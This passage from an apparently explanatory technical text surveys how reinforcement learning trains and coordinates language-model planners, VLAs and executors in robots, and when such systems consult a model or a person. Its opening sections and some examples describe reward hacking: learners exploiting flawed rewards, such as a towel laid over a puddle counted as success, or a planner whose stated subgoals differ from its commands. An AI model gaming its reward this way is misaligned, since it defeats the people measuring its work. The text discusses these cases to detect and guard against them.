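The simplest check is to track success with a measure that isn't used in training. If the reward rises but this measure doesn't, the learner is probably exploiting the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks this gap in models that answer questions about images. It also counts cases where a model is rewarded for a failure after training but wasn't before, which separates faults created by training from those the model already had. Engineers could make the same comparison with a robot by scoring its attempts before and after training.

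The measure used to evaluate a generated reward has to be separate from both the reward and the process that selects it. Eureka's fitness function is separate from its rewards, but Eureka uses it to choose among hundreds of them, so the selected reward may score well because of gaps in the fitness function. One Eureka experiment suggests that such a measure can miss qualities people value. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run using human feedback in words instead of fitness scores. It ran a little slower than the version trained with the best automatic reward, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

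On a real robot, people usually have to provide the separate measure, and checking a small sample gives limited reassurance. If someone checks 40 rewarded attempts and finds no failures, the true failure rate among rewarded attempts could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

#### Reading the code

People can review reward code before training. They can look for bonuses that repeat at every step, check what ends an episode, and calculate the return from an obvious shortcut.

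One of Eureka's published examples shows how easy it is to miss a fault. The reward is for turning an object in a robot hand, and it includes a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Above a speed $v$ of 0.5, the reward function subtracts

$$0.2\, e^{-5(v - 0.5)}$$

This penalty gets smaller as the object spins faster, the opposite of what its name, "angular velocity penalty", suggests. It is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5. The reward may still have produced a good policy, but a reviewer who checked only the names would have missed the problem.

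Engineers can't review a neural scorer line by line, but they can test whether its scores change when they should. Huang and colleagues' reversed videos and negated instructions are good tests of this. Scores should also stay the same when only the wording changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that paraphrasing an instruction can produce contradictory scores for the same robot behavior. A robot could therefore learn different behavior from "clean up the spill" and "wipe up the juice", even if its owner meant the same thing by both.

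#### Retraining the scorer on the robot's own attempts

A learner tends to make attempts unlike any in the scorer's training data. Engineers can collect these attempts, have people label them, and retrain the scorer on them. When Liang and colleagues retrained Robometer on 11,000 robot failures and corrections, its ranking score on that kind of data rose from 0.44 to 0.80. That data didn't come from a robot learning from Robometer, so the result supports the method only indirectly.

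The labels need to come from people or another reliable check. If the scorer labels its own training data, then each time it wrongly accepts a towel laid over a puddle, it adds that mistake to the data as an example of success. Even with good labels, the scorer can't detect what the camera doesn't show. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no access to contact forces or the stability of a grip, so it may miss a problem until the object falls.

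Retraining the scorer also changes the robot's reward. The value function still predicts the old scorer's rewards, so it may keep favoring the towel until new attempts correct it. Engineers who store old attempts for further training also need to rescore them.

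## Training the language-based component with reinforcement learning

In most of the systems so far, engineers use reward to train a skill or a separate policy and leave the language model or VLA unchanged. They can also use reward to train the language-based component itself. A planner trained this way may start to issue different subgoals, and a VLA may stop moving the way its human demonstrators did. How much of the original division of control remains depends on which weights the training can change.

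### The language model as a policy

A language model already fits the definition of a policy, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. The reward is usually 0 until the output is complete, when a checker or a reward model scores it. An agent adds a slower cycle, in which the model writes a full command, then software sends it to the robot or website and returns a new observation.

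Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected. The *advantage* measures the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the spill robot succeeds 50% of the time from its current state, but 70% of the time if it opens the drawer first. Opening the drawer has an advantage of 0.2, so training raises the probability of choosing that action.

*Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaRP, an early robotics example that kept the language model's weights fixed. LLaRP added new layers at both ends of the model, one set to convert camera images into a form the model can process and the other to convert its internal state into actions. Reinforcement learning in a simulated home trained only these layers. LLaRP succeeded on 42% of 1,000 household tasks it had never practiced, 1.7 times the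 rate of the methods it was compared with. By contrast, the system by Carta and colleagues described earlier, which plays in a text-based grid world, uses reward to adjust the language model itself.

### HiPER: one model, with separate credit for planning and acting

If the spill robot fetches the rag but wipes the wrong tile, a single score at the end doesn't show whether the plan or the wiping caused the failure. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model both to plan and to carry out the plan, but calculates the credit for each separately.

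At every step the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the current subgoal, then a command. After KEEP it copies the previous subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. The model therefore chooses an option, carries it out and decides when it ends. Its subgoals are free text, whereas the options in the original framework come from a fixed list.

The training objective is still the expected return, and all three decisions share the language model's weights. Let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, $o_t$ the subgoal and $a_t$ the command. The direction in which training moves the weights is the average, over many episodes, of

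$$\sum_t \Big[ A^{\text{switch}}_t \nabla \log \pi(q_t) + q_t\, A^{\text{high}}_t \nabla \log \pi(o_t) + A^{\text{low}}_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t) \Big]$$

Each probability also depends on what the model has observed and written so far. The factor $q_t$ in the middle term restricts credit for a subgoal to the step where the model chose it.

The method computes advantages from two learned value functions. One estimates the return when the model is about to choose a new subgoal, and the other estimates it while the robot is pursuing a particular subgoal. Suppose the first gives 0.5 when the robot chooses "fetch the rag" and 0.7 when it has the rag and is about to choose again. Ignoring discounting, the subgoal gets a credit of 0.2. If the robot opened the wrong drawer on the way and the second value function fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the command to open that drawer gets −0.1. Training can therefore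 make a good subgoal more likely while making a bad command within it less likely. The full method also passes some credit back from later steps and subgoals.

The credit for switching depends on the gap between the two values:

$$A^{\text{switch}}_t = (q_t - \beta_t)\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the probability that the model switches. Suppose it is 0.2, and the new subgoal is worth 0.8 and the old one 0.5. Then switching earns $(1 - 0.2) \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.24$ and keeping earns $-0.2 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = -0.06$. Sutton and colleagues' interruption rule makes the same comparison, but uses the values to interrupt an option while the agent is running. HiPER uses the values only in training. During operation, the language model writes KEEP or SWITCH, and no value function can change that choice.

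Peng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a household simulation in text, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They started from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 and compared HiPER with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and GiGPO, the strongest earlier method. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
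|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| with PPO | 68.2% | 51.5% |
| with GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% |
| with HiPER | 95.3% | 71.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 14.1% | 19.5% |
| with PPO | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| with GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| with HiPER | 97.4% | 83.3% |

The gains on ALFWorld were largest on tasks where one step depends on another. On tasks that require finding and placing two objects, the larger model reached 95.5% with HiPER, compared with 79.2% with GiGPO. It also passed 80% overall after about 50 training steps, while PPO needed about 140. HiPER's lead with the smaller model on WebShop is much less certain, because its results there varied by 9 points from run to run.

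Some of the improvement comes from the output format. When PPO also trained the smaller model to write switches and subgoals, its success on ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3%. The separate credit accounts for the remaining 14 points. GiGPO reached 91.1% with the same format, about 4 points behind HiPER, which is a small gap for three runs each. Without training, the format lowered the model's success from 8.3% to 2.9%.

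Nobody showed the model which subgoals to write during this training. It switched subgoals often at first, then learned to keep each one for several steps. The published examples are readable, but the objective rewards only success at the task. The model would not be penalized for writing "wipe the floor" while its commands rinse the rag, as long as the floor ends up dry.

#### Keeping reward away from the planner

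Separate networks for planning and execution avoid this. In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) train the planner only by imitation, on recorded pairs of observations and subgoals. They train the executor with reinforcement learning, first on recorded data and then through practice, when a penalty keeps it close to the policy it learned from the recordings. The planner writes the next subgoal once the executor achieves the current one.

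Reward can't teach this planner to write subgoals that only its executor would understand, but it can't teach the planner anything useful either. For example, if the executor never manages to open a stiff drawer, the planner will keep asking for the rag inside it, because the planner's training contains no record of those failures.

### π\*0.6: teaching a VLA which of its actions were good

The company Physical Intelligence used reward to train a whole VLA on real robots. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that writes its next subtask in words, such as picking up a coffee cup, and then generates joint and gripper commands. It generates the commands at 50 Hz and writes subtasks less often.

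The reward is simple enough to suit almost any task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is -1 for every step before the last, 0 for ending in success, and a large negative number for ending in failure. The value of a state on the way to success is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. A separate network with a 670-million-parameter language backbone learns to predict this value from camera images and the instruction.

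The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps is the reward collected along the way plus the change in value:

$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{t+i} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 100 steps to go. If the robot works for 50 steps and the network then predicts 30 more, the advantage is $-50 - 30 + 100 = 20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the rag during those 50 steps and the network then predicts 90 more, the advantage is −40.

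Ordinary reinforcement learning would now raise or lower the probability of each action. That is awkward for this VLA because it generates motions by *flow matching*, gradually turning random noise into a motion, which gives no convenient formula for the motion's probability. Amin and colleagues instead add the line "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the action's advantage exceeded a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The VLA then learns by imitation from all the recordings, good and bad, with these labels attached. During operation, the software always supplies the positive label.

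This works because of Bayes' rule. Let $p(a)$ be how often the recordings contain action $a$ in some situation, and $p(I \mid a)$ the chance that the action earned a positive label. Among the positive examples, the action's frequency is

$$p(a \mid I) \propto p(a)\, p(I \mid a)$$

Suppose the robot dabbed at the puddle in 60% of recordings and dragged the rag across it in 40%. If 20% of the dabs and 80% of the drags received the positive label, then 12% of all recordings are positively labeled dabs and 32% are positively labeled drags. Given the positive label, a well-trained model therefore dabs 27% of the time and drags 73%.

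Like π\*0.6, SayCan multiplies a preference by a success estimate. It does this before every skill, using a value function that engineers can examine or replace while the robot is in use. In π\*0.6, training builds the product into the VLA's weights, and the robot does not use the value function during operation.

The reward directly affects only the VLA's choice of motions, because the label comes after the subtask text and before the motor commands. The model learns by imitation which subtask to do next. Both jobs share weights, so training one can still interfere with the other.

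During training, human operators can take over when the robot gets into trouble. The software labels all their corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that operators always correct well, which the researchers acknowledge isn't guaranteed.

The robots made espresso with a commercial machine, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. On espresso and the harder laundry test, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The company ran these tests itself and human raters judged success, but the tests involved liquids, cloth and time limits, which simulations often leave out.

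Engineers collect a batch of attempts, retrain both networks from the original pre-trained versions to prevent gradual drift, and then collect another batch. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that this schedule allows independent validation between updates. It also recommends reporting human interventions and safety incidents as well as success, which matters because the reward counts only time and success. A robot that wiped faster by knocking over a chair would earn a higher reward unless the person marking the attempt counted that as a failure.

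### Steering a VLA without changing it

A small learned component can also change what a VLA does without changing the VLA's weights. The component can correct the VLA's output or choose the random noise that the VLA takes as input.

With a *residual policy*, the VLA proposes a motion and a small network trained by reinforcement learning adds a correction:

$$a = a_{\text{VLA}} + \delta(s, a_{\text{VLA}})$$

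If the VLA always reaches 2 cm to the left of the rag, the residual can learn to shift the motion 2 cm to the right. It can also produce motions the VLA would never produce, including bad ones. Capping the correction at 1 cm prevents the worst of these, but the robot still misses the rag.

Choosing the noise gives the learner a different kind of influence. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DSRL, the algorithm that the RoboReward and Robometer teams used to test their scorers. It works with flow matching and with *diffusion* policies, which also turn noise into motion. Such a policy normally draws its starting noise $w$ at random. If the rest of the process is deterministic, the noise and the observation together fix the action:

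$$a = \pi_{\text{VLA}}(s, w)$$

DSRL trains a small policy to choose the noise $w$. Suppose the VLA grasps the rag by its corner when one number in the noise is above 1, and by its middle otherwise. Random noise produces a corner grasp about 16% of the time. If corner grasps work better, the small policy can learn to always choose a number above 1.

DSRL treats the VLA as part of the environment. It only needs to send the VLA noise and receive a motion, so it could even steer a proprietary model over the internet. In some real-robot tests, it raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts.

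DSRL learns quickly partly because different noise inputs can produce nearly the same motion. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), which applies DSRL to robot navigation, describes three trained networks: the noise policy, a value function for motions and a value function for noise. Once the robot has tried a motion, the system can estimate the value of every noise input that would have produced it.

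The method can't add a skill that the VLA lacks. If no noise input makes the VLA produce a wiping motion, the noise policy can't produce one either. Freezing the VLA also doesn't guarantee that the robot will behave like the demonstrators, because the VLA imitates them only when the noise comes from the usual random distribution, and a learned noise policy departs from that distribution by design.

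Large VLAs are harder to steer. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that DSRL fails when applied directly to their larger action spaces. If a chunk has 50 motions with 14 numbers each, the policy has to choose 700 numbers. DSRL avoids this by choosing noise for one motion and repeating it across the chunk, which removes the usual variation from one motion to the next. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* instead searches for a single noise input that works well in every situation, so there is no extra network to train.

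Engineers can also use the value function during operation. *OGPO* (2026), which presents a method for training the full policy, describes a version of DSRL that draws several candidates from the noise policy and uses the learned values to choose among them. This combines steering with best-of-N selection, still without training the VLA's own weights.

### HERAKLES: turning plans into skills

In all these systems, the boundary between planning and acting stays roughly where engineers put it, but Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) let it move in *HERAKLES*. Their agent plays a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, with 17 goals that build on each other. To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood and a table.

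The planner is Mistral 7B, a language model that reads a text description of the scene. Reinforcement learning trains an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model, while the original weights stay fixed. The executor is a separate network with about 2 million parameters, 0.03% of the planner's size. It takes in an image and a goal and outputs basic actions, such as moving one square.

At first the planner can call only basic actions. Suppose it collects wood by moving to a tree and chopping. The software records this sequence of basic actions, relabels it as an attempt at the single goal "collect wood", and trains the executor on it. Carta and colleagues call this *compilation*. Once the executor can collect wood reliably, the planner can call "collect wood" as a skill when working on harder goals.

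Before each decision, a success estimator predicts how likely the executor is to achieve each goal from the current state, and the software includes that goal in the list of skills with about that probability. A skill with an estimate of 0.2 appears on roughly one list in five, whereas SayCan would list it every time with a low score. Once a skill has had some training and some success, a minimum probability keeps it on some lists so that the executor continues to practice it.

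The planner's objective also penalizes each decision the planner makes, by multiplying later rewards by $\gamma^{c}$, where engineers choose $c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 10$, that factor is about 0.90. Apart from any discounting within the skills, a reward that arrives during the first skill call keeps its full value, while one that arrives during the fifth is worth about 0.67 of its full value. The planner therefore does better when it assigns more work in each call.

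The record of skill calls shows control shifting from the language-model planner to the executor. During its first 10,000 decisions, the planner mostly called single moves and "go to tree". Over the next 10,000, it called fewer basic actions and more skills. By 25,000, when the goal was to collect wood, the planner called only "collect wood", and the executor handled the whole task.

After 250,000 steps in the game, HERAKLES had a Crafter score of 39.1. This score averages success over all goals, giving extra weight to rare achievements. A language model that chose every basic action itself scored 23.6, and BOSS, which combines skills with a frozen language model, scored 27.6. By repeating what it had learned, HERAKLES also collected four pieces of wood 91% of the time, although it had practiced collecting only one. The language model acting alone did this 7% of the time.

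But the division didn't help on every task. The language model acting alone made a wooden pickaxe in 75% of attempts, compared with 47% for HERAKLES. The rival methods also learned the easy goals sooner, because HERAKLES has to train two policies at the start, which helps it progress later. All the tests took place in one simulated game, with goals and success checks that people had written.

Compilation makes the agent faster but harder to follow. The record used to list each of the planner's steps, such as going to a tree, chopping it and picking up the wood, but after compilation it contains one line, and the steps exist only in the small network's weights. The planner regains control when the skill succeeds or after 64 basic actions. A spill robot that had compiled "clean up the spill" might rinse the rag in the drinking water without the language model evaluating that step.

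### Small orchestrators that call larger models

Reinforcement learning can also train a small language model to hand work to larger ones. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) trains an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters that can answer a question step by step, use tools such as web search, or call other language models. Training changes only the orchestrator, not the models and tools it calls.

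The reward combines the correctness of the result with the cost of reaching it and the user's preferences about which tools to use. The weight on cost helps determine which model the orchestrator calls. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each cent spent subtracts 0.005. If a small model costs 1 cent and a large one 20, the large model is worth calling only if it raises the chance of success by more than $19 \times 0.005 = 0.095$. The orchestrator should therefore use the small model on an easy question, where the two succeed 98% and 99% of the time, and the large one on a hard question, where they succeed 30% and 70% of the time. Doubling the penalty for each cent raises the threshold to 0.19, which moves some questions to the small model even though neither model's ability has changed.

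On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the orchestrator scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was about 2.5 times as efficient. It clearly beat GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, one for using tools and one for finding and combining facts, at about 30% of the cost. The comparison dates from late 2025, and prices and available models have changed since then. The gain also comes from the whole team of models, because the orchestrator could call on strong models when it needed them.

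In a household robot, such an orchestrator could use a small local model to find the rag and call a larger one only to identify an unknown liquid. If the reward penalized calls to the larger model too heavily, the orchestrator would learn to guess what the liquid was.

### What joint training gains and what it costs

Training the planner on results lets it learn what its executor can do. In a study by He and colleagues, frozen planners raised a power plant's costs, while a much smaller trained planner lowered them. HERAKLES's lead over BOSS supports the same conclusion, although the systems also differ in how they obtain their skills. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training both parts together.

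When a planner and executor learn at the same time, each also changes the conditions under which the other learns. A skill call that failed earlier may succeed later, so old experience can mislead the planner. To guard against this, HERAKLES withholds weak skills, trains the executor faster than the planner, and penalizes the planner for moving too far from the original language model. The executor can also forget what it has learned. When the researchers stopped mixing practice on other goals into each update, the score in a separate test fell from about 15 to 10.

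The choice of weights determines what engineers can later replace:

| System | What reward changes | What stays fixed | What a replacement involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRP | Added input and output layers | The language model | A new language model needs newly trained layers |
| HiPER | The language model, as planner and executor | Nothing in the agent | Neither job can be replaced alone |
| Multi² | The executor | The planner | A new executor must handle the same kind of subgoals |
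| π\*0.6 | The VLA | Nothing in the VLA | A new value function has no effect until the VLA retrains |
| DSRL | The noise policy and its value functions | The VLA | A new VLA needs a new noise policy |
| HERAKLES | The planner's adapter and the executor | The planner's original weights | The remaining part has adapted to the old one |
| ToolOrchestra | The orchestrator | The models and tools it calls | A new tool is easy to add, but old habits of choosing may not suit it |

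Designs that keep the model's weights frozen are the easiest to undo. If a DSRL robot learns a bad behavior, such as flinging a rag, engineers can go back to feeding the VLA random noise, which restores its original behavior exactly. With π\*0.6, they can restore an older copy of the weights, but this also discards anything useful the robot learned in that round.

Separate parts are also easier to examine. Amin and colleagues plotted their value function's predictions along videos of the robot, and the predictions dropped when the robot made a mistake. Such a plot can reveal a bad estimate before the next round of training uses it. Engineers could plot HiPER's value functions too, but its planner has no weights of its own to test or freeze, so if training with reward has made the model abandon wet floors too early, retraining it to keep going may also change how it wipes.

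## Asking, deferring and taking over during operation

Training determines what each component can do, but a robot also needs a rule for when control passes between them. Suppose the spill robot is driving to the drawer for the rag when its camera shows a dish towel on the counter. The language model could change the plan, but only if the software sends it the new image in time. Consulting it at every step would cost money and keep the robot waiting. Engineers use four main kinds of rule: a fixed schedule, a check that the current subgoal has finished or run out of time, a threshold on uncertainty, and a policy trained to choose when to consult the language model.

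### Fixed schedules and finished subgoals

In *VLCP* (2026), a vision-language model can rewrite a robot arm's control code after every block of $K$ steps. With a smaller $K$, the model can respond to failures sooner, but it must be called more often. If a failure is equally likely at any moment, the robot continues for an average of about $K/2$ steps before the model can respond. At 10 steps a second, the average delay is 2.5 seconds for $K = 50$. Reducing $K$ to 5 shortens it to 0.25 seconds but requires ten times as many calls.

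VLAs usually carry out a fixed number of motions from each chunk, so they have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the rag shifts mid-chunk, the gripper closes where the rag used to be. *Continue or Replan?* (2026) adds a small network to a frozen VLA to decide how much of each chunk to carry out. Reinforcement learning trains this network on the results of whole attempts, rewarding it for succeeding and for using the VLA sparingly. Average success on 50 simulated tasks rose from 89.9% to 93.9%. On two real-robot tasks, it rose from 74% to 92% and from 44% to 84%.

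Using progress to decide when to call a vision-language model can save far more calls than lengthening a fixed interval between them. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a system that calls the model every five steps with one that calls it only when progress reports indicate that a new plan is needed. With the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$, average calls per episode fell from 57.2 to 0.23. The robot requested a new plan in 11% of episodes, and 61% of those ended in success.

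Calling a model also takes time. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), robots running code written in advance finished each episode in 31 to 35 seconds, while designs that called a remote model during the episode took 43 to 327 seconds. The prewritten code could still respond to the scene because it checked images, the gripper and object positions, and retried failed steps without calling the model.

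In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (2026), once an episode has started, the software calls the planner, GPT-6 Astra, only when a small learned monitor reports that a subtask is complete or that a task-specific event has occurred. The monitor never chooses a subtask, but it has considerable control over when Astra can choose one. If it reports too early that the floor is dry, Astra may move on while the floor is still wet. The monitors in *MotorMind* (2026) can report on a motion but can't silently replace it, because their output format has no field for an action.

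### When2Ask: learning when a query is worthwhile

A rule that waits for the current subgoal to end would send the spill robot past the dish towel and on to the drawer. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM*, trained a separate policy, When2Ask, to choose at every step between continuing the current skill and asking the language model for a new plan. The language model stays frozen, and people wrote the skills by hand in the main tests. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ of the asking policy that give the highest average value of

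$$\sum_t \Big[\gamma^t r_t - \lambda\, \mathbf{1}\big(y_t = \text{Ask and } \omega_t = \omega_{t-1}\big)\Big]$$

$r_t$ is the reward from the task, $y_t$ is the decision whether to ask, and $\omega_t$ is the planned skill. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The policy receives a penalty $\lambda$ only if it asks and gets back the plan it already had.

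Suppose that asking produces a new plan with probability $p$, and that a new plan raises the expected return by $G$. Ignoring later effects, asking is worthwhile when

$$pG > (1-p)\lambda, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{G + \lambda}$$

With $G = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a new plan is above about 5%. Doubling $\lambda$ raises this threshold to 9%. The penalty measures redundancy rather than money or time, so a slow, expensive query incurs no penalty if the plan changes.

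Hu and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where an agent has to find a key and open a locked door. The table gives the average number of queries and the success rate for three of the five tasks:

| When the agent consults the language model | One key | Several colored keys | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a skill finishes or times out | 1.6 queries, 59% | 2.0 queries, 43% | 2.3 queries, 43% |
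| At every step | 25.8 queries, 100% | 62.0 queries, 49% | 39.5 queries, 94% |
| At random, on half of the steps | 12.8 queries, 100% | 23.8 queries, 81% | 20.7 queries, 93% |
| When the learned policy decides to | 4.2 queries, 100% | 3.3 queries, 83% | 6.9 queries, 92% |

Across all five tasks, the learned policy made 82% to 95% fewer queries than a rule that asked at every step, and its success rate was about the same or better. On the task with colored keys, asking at every step did much worse than asking occasionally, perhaps because each extra reply could contain a bad plan. The rule that waited for skills to finish did badly partly because one skill searched the entire room before stopping, so a better stopping condition might have narrowed the gap. The reduction in queries applies only after training, which also requires queries.

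In a more realistic simulated home, the learned policy completed all three stages of a fetching task in 35.6% of trials with 8 queries. Asking at random took 296 queries and succeeded in 1.2%. Asking only after each skill finished succeeded in 2.0%, partly because the robot could end its drive where the apple it had to pick up wasn't visible. The learned policy could interrupt the drive as soon as the apple came into view. Hu and colleagues chose the best of ten training runs for this test, so a typical run may do worse.

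When2Ask's penalty depends on whether the plan changes, regardless of whether the new plan is better. *LaGR-SEQ* (2023) instead rewards asking according to the quality of the language model's answer, so its policy learns to avoid asking in situations where the answers are poor.

In the later *WhatWhen2Ask*, Thirumalai (2025) trained an agent in a simulated home to query outside models (BLIP-2 and GPT-4o) when its confidence is low and a hint is likely to help. Hints that pass a filter become part of the agent's input, but the agent still selects the action. Success rose from 38% to 54%, with queries on fewer than 6% of steps.

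### Handing over when the policy is uncertain

A threshold on uncertainty needs no extra training. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, applied one to a policy that crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. At each step, the software runs the policy's network 100 times, randomly switching off a fifth of its units each time. It adds two measures, how much the runs disagree and how spread out the probabilities are within each run. The sum simplifies to the entropy of the average probabilities $\bar p$:

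$$U = -\sum_a \bar p(a) \log \bar p(a)$$

With four possible moves, $U$ ranges from 0, when one move is certain, to $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, when all are equally likely. When $U$ exceeds a set threshold, a frozen language model chooses the move, and its prompt includes the policy's choice as a suggestion.

Adding the two measures loses some information. If half the runs choose left with certainty and half choose right with certainty, $U$ is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if every run rates left and right as equally good. Advice could help in the first case, but in the second the robot could pick either.

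On maps of the size used in training, the language model brought no clear improvement. Monteiro and colleagues then moved a policy trained on 8×8 maps to 4×4 maps, where it scored 0 alone but 0.95 out of 1 with a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters. However, the uncertainty was above the threshold on every step, so the system always consulted the language model. The result is therefore evidence about combining the two models, but it doesn't test the rule for choosing when to ask.

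The same rule gave control to language models that were too weak to help. These models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and scored at most 0.07 on the small maps. High uncertainty shows that the policy may need help, but not that the other component can provide it. A better rule would hand over control only when the expected gain from the other component's action is large enough to justify asking.

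Engineers can also fix the handover points in advance. In Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a language model identifies critical states in recordings of a policy and suggests an action for each. A lookup table of these actions then overrides the policy in those states, but only during fine-tuning.

### KnowNo: asking a person when several options remain

Sometimes only the owner knows the answer, such as whether the towel on the counter is for guests. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo to send such decisions to a person:

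1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each letter a probability. Scoring letters instead of sentences avoids penalizing steps that take more words to describe.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

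#### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a limit on future errors. Engineers collect $N$ situations for which they know the correct option. Each situation gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. For a target error rate $\epsilon$, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

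$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, this is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. Suppose the language model gives the rag 0.5, the mop 0.35 and the vacuum cleaner 0.1. The rag and the mop both remain, so the robot asks which to use. If the rag had 0.8, the robot would fetch it without asking.

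The method works because a new situation from the same source, when ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and then the correct option stays on the list. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with the weaker GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

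#### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers could have collected, as well as over new situations, so the threshold from any one set may fall short of it. With 99 cases, there is about a 1% chance that the threshold keeps the correct option less than 82% of the time. KnowNo therefore uses 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds with 99% confidence for the set actually collected. For tasks with several steps, each calibration case is a whole sequence, and its score comes from the step where the correct option had the lowest probability.

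The guarantee also averages over decisions with and without help. Suppose the robot receives 1,000 requests, asks its owner for help with 700 and gets all of those right. If it gets 90 of the other 300 wrong, its overall success rate is 91%, which meets a 90% target. But it is wrong in 30% of the cases where nobody checks its choice.

A robot can fail at a task even when its plan is correct. In kitchen tests with a target of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the robot can carry out its chosen action, the text describes the relevant objects correctly, and the person answers faithfully.

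The calibration can fail without warning when conditions change. If engineers calibrate the robot in tidy kitchens but it then works in a cluttered one, the correct option may score below 0.3 in a quarter of cases instead of a tenth. Success can then be at most 75%, although the settings still show a 90% target. A new prompt or language model also changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. Recalibration takes work, since labeling 400 multi-step cases took about four hours.

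#### Putting a price on questions

An owner might not accept a robot that asks about two-thirds of its tasks. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, used reinforcement learning to train a household assistant whose decision to ask takes the cost of a question into account. It also has a limited budget of questions. They measure its performance with

$$U = \frac{\text{number of correct actions}}{\text{number of steps} + \text{number of questions}}$$

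If the robot helps correctly in 60 of 100 steps without asking, $U$ is 0.6. One more question raises $U$ only if it increases the chance of a correct action by more than 0.6. That is a high threshold for asking whether a bottle contains bleach, because $U$ counts a dangerous mistake the same as fetching the wrong cloth. In simulated homes with simulated people, PACT improved both accuracy and $U$ over a version that never asked. But once the budget runs out, the robot has to act no matter how uncertain it is.

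### Keeping a fallback available while the language model responds

All these rules determine when to ask, but the robot may keep moving while it waits for an answer. Suppose the spill robot is driving at 0.5 meters per second and detects something unfamiliar, perhaps a live cable, in the puddle 1 meter ahead. It can brake at 1 meter per second squared. At speed $v$, with a delay of $K$ seconds before braking at rate $a$, it needs a distance of

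$$vK + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the answer came instantly, the robot would need 0.125 meters to stop. With a 3-second delay, it needs 1.625 meters and drives into the puddle before the language model's instruction to stop arrives. To be able to stop in time, it has to slow to about 0.32 meters per second as soon as it detects the object, before it is clear whether there is any danger.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) builds this delay into the controller of a delivery drone. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and raises an alarm if no list from earlier, normal operation is similar. In one test, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. In another, a second drone occupied the landing site, so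 the delivery drone had to go elsewhere.

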